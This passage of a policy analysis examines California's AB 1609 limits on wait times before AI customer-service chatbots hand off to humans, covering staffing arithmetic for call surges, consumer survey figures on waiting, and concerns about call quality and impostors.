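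Queues are a more serious difficulty because demand is uneven. In a comment on the five-minute version, Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the deadlines too rigid. Suppose an airline has 12 employees who each take 10 calls an hour, and it normally receives 100 calls an hour. A storm brings 300 an hour for the last four hours of the day. To answer everyone at once, the airline would need 30 employees. With 12, it answers 480 callers and owes the other 720 a call. To make those calls during the next ten-hour day, alongside 1,000 ordinary ones, it needs:

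(720 + 1,000) / (10 × 10) = 17.2, or 18 employees

The appointment option in the final act thus cuts the peak considerably, but it does so by making customers wait, which suits a billing question better than a question about a flight that leaves that night. The exception for emergencies may cover the worst days. Even a 15-minute wait may be too long for many customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group, or about 13% of all respondents, would wait eleven minutes or more.

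The trade group Internet Works told the committee that time limits push employees to value speed over solving the problem. AB 1609 limits wait times but not call length, so a company can comply by adding staff. But a manager with a fixed budget will be tempted to shorten calls instead, which would affect unusual cases in the same way as a target for call length. A regulator could watch for this by asking how many customers contact the company again within a week about the same problem. Neither California's act nor New York's proposed logs, as PYMNTS describes them, would collect that figure.

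Internet Works also warned that telephone support can be less secure than online tools, for example because recordings may contain sensitive information. The act lets a company without a telephone line offer access to a person in another way, such as through a chat inside an account the customer has already logged in to. This reduces the risk from recordings but not from impostors who call repeatedly.

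A law could take the risk of impostors into account and still guarantee that a customer's case reaches someone with the authority to resolve it. For example, it could let a bank connect the fire victim within ten minutes to an employee who cannot unfreeze accounts. That employee would have to accept his fire report and pass it that day to a reviewer who can unfreeze them.
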